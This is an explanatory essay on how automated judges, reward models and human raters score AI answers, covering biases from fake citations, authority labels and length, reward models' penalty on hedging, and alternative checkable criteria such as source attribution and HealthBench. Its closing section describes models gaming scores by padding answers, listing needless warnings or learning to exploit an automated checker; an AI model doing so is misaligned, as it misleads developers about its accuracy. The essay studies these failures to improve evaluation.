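An automated judge can compare thousands of answers. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) collected 414,000 scores for *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, a study of how language models screen job applications. That is far more than they could have got from people. But unless a developer gives the judge tools, it can't look up a writer's reputation or open a reference. It has only the text and what it learned in training, so it may recognise a famous textbook but can't check whether an obscure one exists.

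Using one judge for everything also makes its faults matter more. If 200 crowdworkers have different quirks, these partly cancel out, but a single model has the same quirks in every comparison. A model is convenient to study, however, because researchers can show it the same two answers again with one detail changed, and the first trial won't affect the second.

### Fake references

According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that invented citations could make automated judges less accurate. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested six judges in a similar way. Each judge first chose between two answers. The researchers then had a language model invent a plausible source, such as a book with an author, year and page number. They added it to one answer and asked the judge to choose again. Since the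 source didn't exist, it gave the judge no reason to change its verdict. Because automated judges are partly random, the researchers also repeated the comparison with nothing added, to see how often the verdict changed anyway.

| Judge | Verdicts changed with a fake reference | Verdicts changed on a plain repeat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 points |
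| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 point |

The last column roughly measures how much the reference mattered. The test used only 150 comparisons, so the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo could easily be due to chance. The figures also count every changed verdict, including any that went against the answer with the reference. However, Ye and colleagues describe judges that gave the citations as a reason for preferring an answer. Fake books and quotations had more influence than fake web addresses.

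When the researchers asked the judges GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for sources of bias in the material for a comparison, each identified the fake authority in 84% of cases. A developer could run this check before judging starts, although it would miss some fakes.

Ye and colleagues found that biases generally changed fewer verdicts on questions with a factual answer. They suggest that the two answers to these questions differed more in quality, so a surface cue rarely outweighed the difference. That would fit the weak claim, with cues deciding the verdict only when the answers are similarly accurate. But the researchers mostly tested different biases on factual questions than on the others, so the gap may partly come from the biases they chose.

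### Judges from 2025 and 2026

*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested whether source labels swayed GPT-4o and a Gemini model when they compared answers. For example, the researchers labelled one answer as human and the other as from an unknown source, then swapped the labels. Both judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and preferred either to answers labelled as unknown. For a set of plain-language explanations, the researchers also used the label "expert", which GPT-4o favoured more strongly than any other source label.

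Such a preference could be reasonable if the labels were reliable, but a judge without tools can't check them, and anyone can write "expert" above an answer. The effect of date labels is harder to defend. When judging creative writing, GPT-4o favoured texts dated 2025 over texts dated 1950, with a net shift of 16% in its verdicts, compared with 4% for Gemini. These shortcuts are described as "unacknowledged" in the paper's subtitle. A developer who reads a judge's explanations might notice that it keeps praising citations, but would miss a preference that never appears in them.

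Newer judges have lost some of the old biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared five language models from 2026 with typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge. The language models had almost stopped favouring an answer because of its position, the best-known fault of earlier judges. Telling them which answer most people preferred no longer biased them either. But emotional wording and appeals to authority still biased them, and extra length still biased all five.

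The authority effect appeared when the researchers added the appeal to authority to the better of the two answers. A judge that had first picked that answer and then switched to the other would have been moving away from the appeal, so some current judges may be marking such appeals down. That would be sensible if the authority were invented, but it could also penalise an honest writer who cites a real one.

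Judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Largely the same alterations changed the verdicts of the language models and the typed decision models, and the effects of individual prompts on the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.95. Taking a majority vote among several judges does little to correct one judge's faults when the judges fail on the same comparisons.

### Scoring job applications

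Cover letters are a natural test of surface cues because language models have made them easy to write. Pagan and colleagues used ten job advertisements with 50 CVs for each, and had 11 models each write a letter for every candidate. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Because the models all wrote for the same candidates, differences between candidates can't explain why one model's letters scored higher than another's.

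When the evaluators were given only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. Measurable features explained much of the preference. The evaluators rewarded similarity in meaning to the job advertisement far more than anything else, followed by readability, and also gave higher scores for longer words and more assertive language. Similarity to the advertisement can indicate quality, since a good letter should address the job, but a model can also achieve it by repeating the employer's words.

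The researchers then gave the evaluators some source evidence by adding the CV. The largest advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 to 0.12. Evaluators also agreed much less about which model had written the best letter, with the average correlation between their rankings falling from 0.63 to 0.27, but they still agreed very closely about which candidates were best. This is unusually direct evidence that judges rely less on style when they know something about the person behind the text, even though the evaluators couldn't verify the CV.

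Style still affected some outcomes. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for each job used letters by Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones used letters by DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the stronger candidates per job lost their place in the top half because of the difference in models, in addition to the roughly two who would have lost it even if everyone had used the same model. "Stronger" means that the evaluator had rated the CV more highly, so nobody knows which candidates would have done the job better.

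Some evaluators also favoured their own writing. When the CV was included, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favour its own. Developers who train a model on its own judgements could therefore reinforce its existing tendencies without making it more accurate.

### Which evidence changes a model's own answer

Other experiments test whether a text changes a model's answer. Their results can differ from scoring results, even for the same model and text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked models to rate how convincing passages were and found little relation between the ratings and which passages the models' answers followed.

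Their main experiment used disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, the researchers collected passages from real web pages. They gave a model two at a time, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and told it to answer using only those passages. A passage's win rate was how often the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers then edited passages to see which changes raised the win rate, compared with adding a harmless "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

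Adding scientific references, using a more objective tone or switching to technical language made little difference or lowered the win rate. Making the passage look more relevant raised it, for instance by adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question, even though that sentence contains no evidence about aspartame. The models therefore responded to the appearance of relevance, not of expertise. The evaluators of job applications also gave the most weight to how closely a letter matched the advertisement.

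This is evidence against the idea that language models favor anything that looks scholarly. It is consistent with the experiment with fake references, because a judge comparing two short answers may use a citation to break a near tie, while a model reading two long passages has much more information to use. Wan and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier. The passages also had no web addresses or dates, so the experiment can't show how much weight the models would have given a well-known source.

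An endorser's stated expertise can strongly affect a model's answers. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying that a certain kind of person thought a particular answer was right. For the medical questions, the endorser ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On one set of these questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time without an endorsement. A correct endorsement from the physician raised this to 92%, and a wrong one lowered it to 19%. A wrong endorsement from the first-year student lowered it by only two percentage points. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident.

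A model that is right about half the time has reason to defer somewhat to a physician, and it could not determine how many of the endorsements were wrong. The danger is that a user or a web page can easily make a false claim to be a physician. The size of the effect in ordinary use is also uncertain, because the researchers read the models' answers from the probabilities of the answer letters and didn't let them reason first. One model scored 11 points higher on mathematics when a professor endorsed a wrong answer, which suggests that its score without an endorsement was a poor measure of its ability.

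Mammen and colleagues also gave a model correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, with no labels, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. Subtracting this difference made the model less likely to follow a wrong endorsement labelled as an expert's. An expert's title and expert-sounding prose may therefore influence a model through some of the same internal features, which would make it harder for developers to teach a model to trust one but not the other.

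Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested whether authority can change an answer that a model already gets right. Ni took 300 questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven preliminary checks and added a note recommending a wrong answer. Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by 10 to 27 percentage points, and so did replacing hedged wording with assertive wording. Whether the authority was a professor of the subject or the organiser of the session made a difference of less than two points. An organiser needn't know the subject, so the model seems to have responded to status more than to expertise.

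The content of the note mattered too. Errors rose from 1% to 67% when a note with a persuasive but false argument came before the question, while a short note that only named the answer had much less effect. Deference varies greatly between models. Ni cites another 2026 study in which a note from a "verified source" changed 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Developers can evidently build models that resist this kind of pressure, at least on questions the models can answer.

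These experiments suggest that judging may be more reliable if the judge solves the problem itself before reading anyone else's answer, though they don't measure how a judge would score an answer. Ye and colleagues found that solving the problem first generally made judges more accurate, by less than one percentage point for GPT-4-Turbo and by seven for GLM-4. It may also make a judge harder to mislead, but harder to correct. In Ni's experiment, showing the model its earlier correct reasoning removed most of the harm from a short wrong note and about half the harm from a false argument. But when the earlier reasoning was wrong, showing it to the model cut the share of mistakes that a short correct note could fix from 80% to 23%.

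### How reward models inherit a dislike of hedging

A reward model picks up any feature that helps predict which answer people chose. Suppose two answers differ only in that one begins with "I think", and people choose the one without it 55% of the time. A well-fitted Bradley–Terry model would score that answer ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. This difference is small, but a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the one without "I think" every time. Selection can therefore turn a slight human preference into a consistent pattern in the language model's writing.

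Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a much larger lead in a public reward model. They gave it questions about capital cities and varied how certain the response sounded. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe" scored −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 5.89 points means a 99.7% chance that people would prefer the plain statement to the hedged one.

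The preference labels used to train this reward model showed a much weaker dislike of hedges. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts people preferred and 5.02% of the ones they rejected, and people chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model seems to have greatly amplified this small dislike, though the short test responses may also have been unlike the texts it was trained on. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts. This differs from the experiment in which assertive answers got higher quality scores, but a plain statement can sound assertive without any emphatic phrase. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, nearly 90% of the time.

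Penalising hedges can remove useful information. When the researchers asked nine chatbots from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, the emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. Both figures are low, since guessing would score 25%, but a reader could still have treated a hedge as a warning. The researchers also compared models before and after training on human preferences. The earlier versions hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, and the trained versions did the opposite.

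Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of confidence more cleanly than most of the experiments with people did. They made two copies of a response and added a line to each with a confidence score from 0 to 10. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. The scores contained no information about quality, but the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. When they gave the low score to the better of two responses and the high score to the worse one, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than before.

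It is less clear how much harm this does in training. Leng and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. They say ordinary training with a reward model widens this gap, but their results are mixed. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gap narrowed in 9 of 12 comparisons. For a Mistral model of similar size answering without step-by-step reasoning, it widened in 5 of 6, by less than two percentage points each time. Training often made the Llama model more accurate, so some of its extra confidence was justified.

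The researchers also tested a correction. They removed the confidence line, had the reward model score the answer alone, and then adjusted that score:

adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer alone, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 points if s is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if s is 0.1. For an answer one point below average, the adjustments are reversed. On one set of common-sense questions, the Llama model's gap was 4.6 percentage points with this correction and 17.3 after ordinary training, while its accuracy was about the same.

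However, "above average" in this formula means above average according to the reward model. If the reward model overrates answers that look expert, the correction will also teach the language model to be confident about those answers, including wrong ones.

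## Criteria that fit text without an author

The correction that Leng and colleagues tested depends on which answers a reward model scores highly, which depends on what developers ask raters to look for. Few developers publish their instructions to raters. The published ones mostly have raters judge the answer itself rather than its author, but raters don't always have the time or knowledge to do that.

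### What developers ask raters to judge

The best-known instructions come from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The contractors also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the user's instructions.

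OpenAI asked contractors to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, none of which requires the text to have an author. A truthful answer contained accurate information and didn't mislead the user, and a truthful summary didn't add details missing from the original. A helpful answer was clear, dealt with what the user meant to ask and didn't ramble. In borderline cases, contractors asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

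OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from labels in which a more helpful answer could rank above a more truthful one.

Google's contract raters for Gemini, its chatbot, also score answers for truthfulness, but Google hasn't published their instructions. TechCrunch's *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* (2024) reported on internal guidelines for raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Until December 2024, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Google then wanted them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if the text was incomplete or if they needed special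 consent to view harmful content.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. This is a fair defence if Google uses the notes and keeps a non-expert's view of style separate from judgements of accuracy. If it combines the two in one score, a rater who knows nothing about cardiology will reward a cardiology answer largely for its presentation. Google's search raters, by contrast, can release a task that is too specialised for them.

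Raters also have little time. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) described a rater whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which they had to read, fact-check and rate an answer of about 500 words. Reading the answer takes about two minutes at an ordinary pace, so if it contains 20 factual claims, the rater has about 40 seconds to check each one. These limits come from individual workers' accounts, and other projects may have had different ones.

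### AI Overviews in the rater guidelines

Google's rater guidelines of September 2025 appear to be the newest detailed public instructions that cover a model's answers. They include three examples of AI Overviews. Google told Search Engine Land that the update didn't change its guidance to raters. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025), the new examples seem to mirror older ones for featured snippets (web page extracts shown at the top of the results) and knowledge panels (boxes of facts).

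In one example, a user in Las Vegas searches for the cost of a camel. The overview is a helpful starting point, but it doesn't fully cover what someone there might want to know, such as the local price or the cost of caring for the animal. Google rates it Moderately Meets, the middle of the five Needs Met grades. Another user wants to know the speed of Novak Djokovic's fastest serve. The overview says only "over 200 km/h", so it gets the next grade down, Slightly Meets. The last user wants to compare the non-dairy options at two ice cream shops in Santa Cruz. The overview mentions one sorbet at one shop, so it gets the lowest grade, Fails to Meet.

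Google shows these results as pictures and doesn't name the product in its explanations, so identifying them takes some inference. Five examples under these three grades were new in September. The explanations for two of them refer to ordinary landing pages, the pages that open when a user clicks a result, so the other three are probably AI Overviews. Search consultant Haynes (2025) places one AI Overview under Slightly Meets and two under Fails to Meet, but the guidelines put the camel example under Moderately Meets.

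All three explanations criticise the overview for being vague or incomplete. None of them mentions a factual error, a source or the party responsible for the text.

Raters score text such as an AI Overview for how well it meets the searcher's need, but the guidelines give them no way to score its E-E-A-T. They consider E-E-A-T when rating Page Quality, which they must base on the landing page, and some results don't come with a Page Quality scale. A rater might therefore assess the E-E-A-T of a hospital's page that an AI Overview links to, but not that of the overview itself.

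Trust still matters indirectly. An informational result must be accurate to earn Highly Meets, and medical results must normally agree with the scientific consensus. Raters have to check a specific fact before giving it the top grade. One of Google's older examples separates the quality of a source from the accuracy of an answer. Someone asks how many octaves a guitar has, and the result gives the number for a piano. The linked page is a good page about pianos and deserves a Page Quality rating between Medium+ and High, but the answer gets Fails to Meet.

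In some tasks, Google tells raters to rate only the text on the results page and not to open linked pages. A rater who followed this instruction for an AI Overview couldn't check whether its sources supported it. Google doesn't say how often it uses such tasks for AI Overviews.

The Djokovic example is reasonable, since the user wanted one number. But it could encourage a model to replace an honest approximation with a precise guess if raters didn't check the figure. Another new example has a similar risk. A user asks how long the film *Oppenheimer* is, and the linked page quotes an actor who thinks it's almost three hours. Google rates the result Fails to Meet because the actor's uncertainty doesn't give the user confidence in the answer. Penalizing uncertainty makes sense for a film with an official running time, but not for a medical question where the evidence is uncertain.

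On October 1, 2026, Google began asking more of publishers, telling them that it is critical to check AI-generated text by hand for accuracy before publishing it, Search Engine Journal reported. Google's reason was that models predict likely words and don't retrieve facts. Nobody can check an AI Overview by hand before it appears, because Google generates it after a user searches, so any checking has to happen on samples or through software.

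### A checkable replacement for each quality

Each part of E-E-A-T can be replaced with a criterion that doesn't depend on a human author. The proposals in this table use existing methods, although no developer appears to have adopted all of them as a single standard.

| Quality | What a search rater looks for | Replacement for a model's answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | First-hand or life experience | A disclosed record of what the system did | Compare the answer with a log that the model couldn't edit |
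| Expertise | The creator's knowledge or skill | Measured accuracy of this version on this kind of question | Look up results from a recent test with the same tools and settings |
| Authoritativeness | A reputation as a go-to source | Cited sources that support the claim | Open each source and find the relevant passage |
| Trust | An accurate, honest, safe and reliable page | Accurate claims, confidence that matches accuracy, and disclosure | Check claims independently, compare confidence with results, and look for missing disclosures |

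A judge can't get all of this evidence from the answer alone and would also need the log and the test results. But a log can't show what it is like to use a product over time, and test results may no longer apply after the model is updated. Disclosure should include the model's version, whether it searched the web, who is responsible for the service and whether anyone paid for a recommendation. The judge can see when a disclosure is missing, but may need outside evidence to check whether the disclosures provided are true.

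Checking whether a model's stated confidence is accurate requires a record of many answers. A tester could collect every answer that the model gave with 80% confidence and count how many were right. If only 60% were, the model was overconfident.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, uses a penalty to score a model's stated confidence. If a model gives its answer a probability c of being right, the penalty is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a type of question. If it states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The average penalty is 0.30 if it always states 100%, and 0.25 if it always states 50%. A model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true accuracy, whatever that is, so the score doesn't penalize a justified "I'm not sure" the way many reward models do.

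One answer is too little to judge calibration, just as one rainy day can't show that a forecast of 20% was wrong. The tester also needs numerical probabilities, but ordinary chatbot answers use words such as "probably", which people interpret differently.

### Testing whether a source supports a claim

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google developed a test for the authoritativeness row, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). It applies to statements about the outside world, such as a claim about a drug, but not to a greeting.

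An annotator works in two stages:

1. Decide whether the statement is understandable in its context. "It raises the risk" passes only if the reader can work out what raises the risk of what.
2. Read the source and decide whether it fully supports the statement. A useful test is whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, ..." with the statement added at the end.

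The annotator shouldn't fill gaps from their own knowledge. A true statement fails if it isn't in the source, and a false statement passes if the source contains the same mistake. This makes the task much easier for non-experts, who need to understand the source but not to know whether it is right.

Rashkin and colleagues tested AIS through human evaluations of two sets of conversational questions and answers, a set of news summaries and a set of sentences written from tables. They concluded that AIS could serve as a common measure of support across different tasks. No single measure has become standard since. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in 134 papers on evidence-based text, and they say the field lacks unified benchmarks.

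A developer could apply the test to a chatbot by splitting its answer into separate claims, running both stages on each claim and reporting the share that passes. Audits of citations already do something similar. Whoever splits the answer has to keep its qualifiers, because changing "may cause dizziness" to "causes dizziness" changes the claim. Annotators can also disagree about how much a reader may infer from a source, such as whether a page that gives the maximum dose for adults supports a statement about an 80-year-old.

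AIS doesn't measure the quality of the source, so a claim about vaccines could pass if a conspiracy website fully supported it. Google's original criteria are still useful because the cited page usually has an author or publisher that a rater can research. A judge could use AIS to compare the answer with the page and E-E-A-T to assess the page.

### HealthBench

A source test also can't detect what an answer leaves out. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tries to solve this by having physicians describe in advance what a good answer should contain. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped to write.

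Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the tested model writes a reply. Physicians have already written criteria for that particular conversation and given each one between −10 and 10 points. A good reply might earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for recommending a dangerous dose. An automated judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is

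points earned / total positive points available.

This uses human expertise without requiring an expert to read every new answer. It also gives the automated judge a narrower task. Tone has much less room to influence the verdict when the question is "Does the reply tell the user to call an ambulance?" rather than "Which reply is better?" About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and only 8% communication quality.

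When HealthBench appeared in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. Newer models have since scored higher. GPT-4o was also one of the models that did well on complete scenarios in the Oxford trial. The two tests measure different things, but HealthBench gives credit for skills that the Oxford scenarios didn't require, including asking for missing information.

HealthBench compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' on a smaller set of criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. That is reassuring about those criteria, but a single physician may have written many of the others, and another physician might have chosen different ones. HealthBench also can't replace a trial with members of the public, just as an examination can't.

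The scoring may also favour long answers, because a reply that covers more possibilities can earn more points. Some criteria penalise unnecessary detail, but they apply only where a physician included them.

### Adjusting for style

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare answers from two unnamed models. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) describes how the site estimates how models would rank if differences in style didn't affect the votes.

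The adjustment extends the Bradley–Terry model. For every vote, the researchers measured the difference between the answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They then estimated the effect of these features at the same time as each model's strength. With one feature, the formula is

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + k × d))).

Here r is a model's strength, d is the standardised difference in the feature, and k is how much voters respond to it. The leaderboard ranks models by r and leaves out k × d.

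Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The site later made the adjusted ranking its default.

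This adjustment takes little extra work because it uses votes the site already has, but it corrects only for the features the researchers count. A model can still gain from false confidence, technical vocabulary or an invented anecdote. The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. If longer answers win partly because they contain necessary warnings, the formula can't separate the value of those warnings from voters' preference for length.

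Even perfect control for style wouldn't make the votes a measure of accuracy. Suppose two answers about a rare disease have the same length and layout, and no voter can tell which is right. The adjusted ranking would still depend on whatever else the voters liked.

### Scoring accuracy and presentation separately

Asking for separate scores is simpler than trying to remove the influence of style from a single vote. In Ng and colleagues' study of lifestyle advice for people affected by cancer, specialists gave the advice separate scores for correctness, tone and length. The developers also checked its claims about users' diaries and traced its general statements to the website they were meant to come from.

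The specialists gave correctness an average of 4.02 out of 5, but the developers couldn't trace about seven of the 31 general statements they checked (22%) to the retrieved pages. They didn't consider these statements harmful. Both results could be right, since a specialist can recognise good advice that isn't on the website. But correctness scores alone wouldn't have shown that the system was adding material of its own.

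The division of work also had a gap. The specialists couldn't see the diaries for privacy reasons, so they couldn't tell whether the advice responded to a real pattern in someone's sleep. The developers could check this but weren't medical experts.

Ng and colleagues suggest an average for each group, which partly undoes the benefit of separate scores. An answer that specialists gave 2 for correctness and 5 for both tone and length would average 4, slightly more than the 3.92 average for Ng and colleagues' system. A better rule would set a minimum for correctness and compare presentation only among the answers that pass.

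Asking people to score each criterion separately doesn't guarantee that they judge it separately. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked answers as having factual errors when they were only off topic, apparently because they already disliked the answers. One remedy is to give accuracy checkers a plain list of claims without the original wording, and to ask other people about clarity and tone. The checkers would then have less style to react to, but a list can hide errors in how an answer connects its claims.

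Liu, Zhang and Liang found in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) that answers people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. A single overall score would make a system with fluent but poorly cited answers look good while hiding the reason to distrust it.

### A medication answer under both sets of criteria

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot advises against ibuprofen because the combination makes serious bleeding more likely. It recommends paracetamol instead and adds that paracetamol doesn't affect warfarin. It links each of these claims to the same page of a national drug formulary.

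The advice about ibuprofen is right, and paracetamol is usually the safer choice. But the last claim is wrong, because regular doses of paracetamol over several days can strengthen warfarin's effect. In this invented example, the formulary page includes that warning.

A search rater applying the original criteria would first note that the question is high-stakes and calls for expertise rather than personal experience. No pharmacist wrote the answer, so the rater has no training to look up. The developer may be well known, but not as a source on drug interactions. The answer does link to the formulary, which is authoritative. To judge trust, the rater should research the important claims as far as time allows, starting with the one about the danger of ibuprofen.

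The rating would then depend on how strictly the rater treated the lack of an author. In one of Google's examples, a page about the symptoms of dehydration is untrustworthy partly because it shows no evidence of medical expertise. A strict rater could mark the chatbot's answer down for the same reason, but would have to do so even if every word were correct. A more lenient rater might confirm the ibuprofen warning, notice the formulary link and give a high rating. Either rater could reach their rating without noticing the mistake about paracetamol.

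With the replacement criteria, the judge would start with the record. The log shows that the system opened the formulary page before it answered, so the links weren't just added afterwards, but the summary could still be inaccurate. If this version also got 552 of 600 recent drug-interaction questions right, or 92%, the judge would have a reason to take the answer seriously, though about one answer in 12 would still be wrong.

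The judge then opens the cited page. The page supports the claims about ibuprofen and about paracetamol being the safer choice, but contradicts the claim that paracetamol has no effect. So two of the three claims are accurate and supported. The chatbot stated all three with equal certainty, so the user couldn't tell from the wording which was the unsupported one. It did disclose that an AI wrote the answer and which version it was.

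A physician's criteria would cover what the source test misses. Suppose they give 10 points for advising against ibuprofen, 5 for explaining the bleeding risk and 5 for telling the user to speak to a pharmacist if the pain lasts more than a few days. They subtract 8 for the false claim that paracetamol doesn't affect warfarin. The answer makes that claim and omits the pharmacist advice, so it earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of a possible 20 points, or 35%. Deleting the false claim would raise the score to 75%, and also adding the missing advice would raise it to 100%.

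These point values are arbitrary, and another physician might penalise the error more or less. But the developer can tell from the result which sentence to remove and what to add, while a low rating for lacking an author would give them nothing to correct.

### Cost, disagreement and gaming

Checking every claim is expensive. A rater who spent three minutes on each of an answer's ten claims would need half an hour, twice the time limit in the Guardian's report. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, because a second opinion would have cost more. To have every claim checked, a developer that relies on cheap preference labels would have to pay more or collect fewer of them.

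A developer can estimate how often a system's claims are supported by checking one randomly chosen claim from each of many answers. Checking 1,000 answers this way, at three minutes per claim, would take 50 hours. If 80% of the claims were supported, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Checking all ten claims in each of 100 answers would take just as long but would probably be less precise, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

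Random checks can also work in training. If one claim in ten is false, checking one claim at random will find a false one only 10% of the time. Over many answers, though, a model that makes twice as many false claims will be caught about twice as often. This doesn't help the person taking warfarin, who needs to know about one particular answer. For high-stakes questions, a company might have to check claims automatically before showing them, or refuse to answer when it can't find support.

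Expert disagreement is harder to solve with money. Physicians can disagree about whether an answer is accurate, how serious a mistake is and which advice matters most, and a precise-looking score can hide these disagreements. But preference labels have the same problem, since Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Some replacement criteria require less expert agreement than others. Two doctors who disagree about the best treatment can often agree about what a guideline recommends, which is all a source test requires. Where experts are divided, a judge can check whether the answer reports the disagreement. If specialists are split 60 to 40 on a treatment, an answer that presents either side as settled is misleading, even if that side later turns out to be right. A developer can also publish how often its experts disagreed and leave the most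 disputed criteria out of the main score, as HealthBench does with its smaller set.

Relying on consensus can penalise a correct answer that most experts haven't yet accepted. Google accepts this error for medical pages unless the user is clearly looking for an alternative view, and it is probably the safer one for patients who can't judge the dispute themselves.

Models and people can also exploit the new criteria. If an answer makes ten claims and two are false, 80% are accurate. Adding ten trivial facts, such as that warfarin is a medicine, raises accuracy to 90% without fixing either error. Counting serious errors per answer removes this reward. A model trained on physicians' criteria may list every possible warning to collect points, so the criteria need penalties for irrelevant advice. A developer could train on the test questions, so somebody else should keep a private set. Anyone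 who wants support for a false claim can publish a page that contains it, which is another reason to assess the cited source as well as whether it matches the claim.

The replacement criteria are harder to fake than a confident tone, because it is usually difficult to find a reputable page that supports a false claim. This advantage is smaller if a developer uses an automated checker in training, because the model may learn to write claims that the checker wrongly accepts. To detect this, the developer would need to keep some human checks out of training and compare their scores with the automated ones. If the automated scores rose while the human scores stayed the same, the model would probably have learned to exploit the checker.
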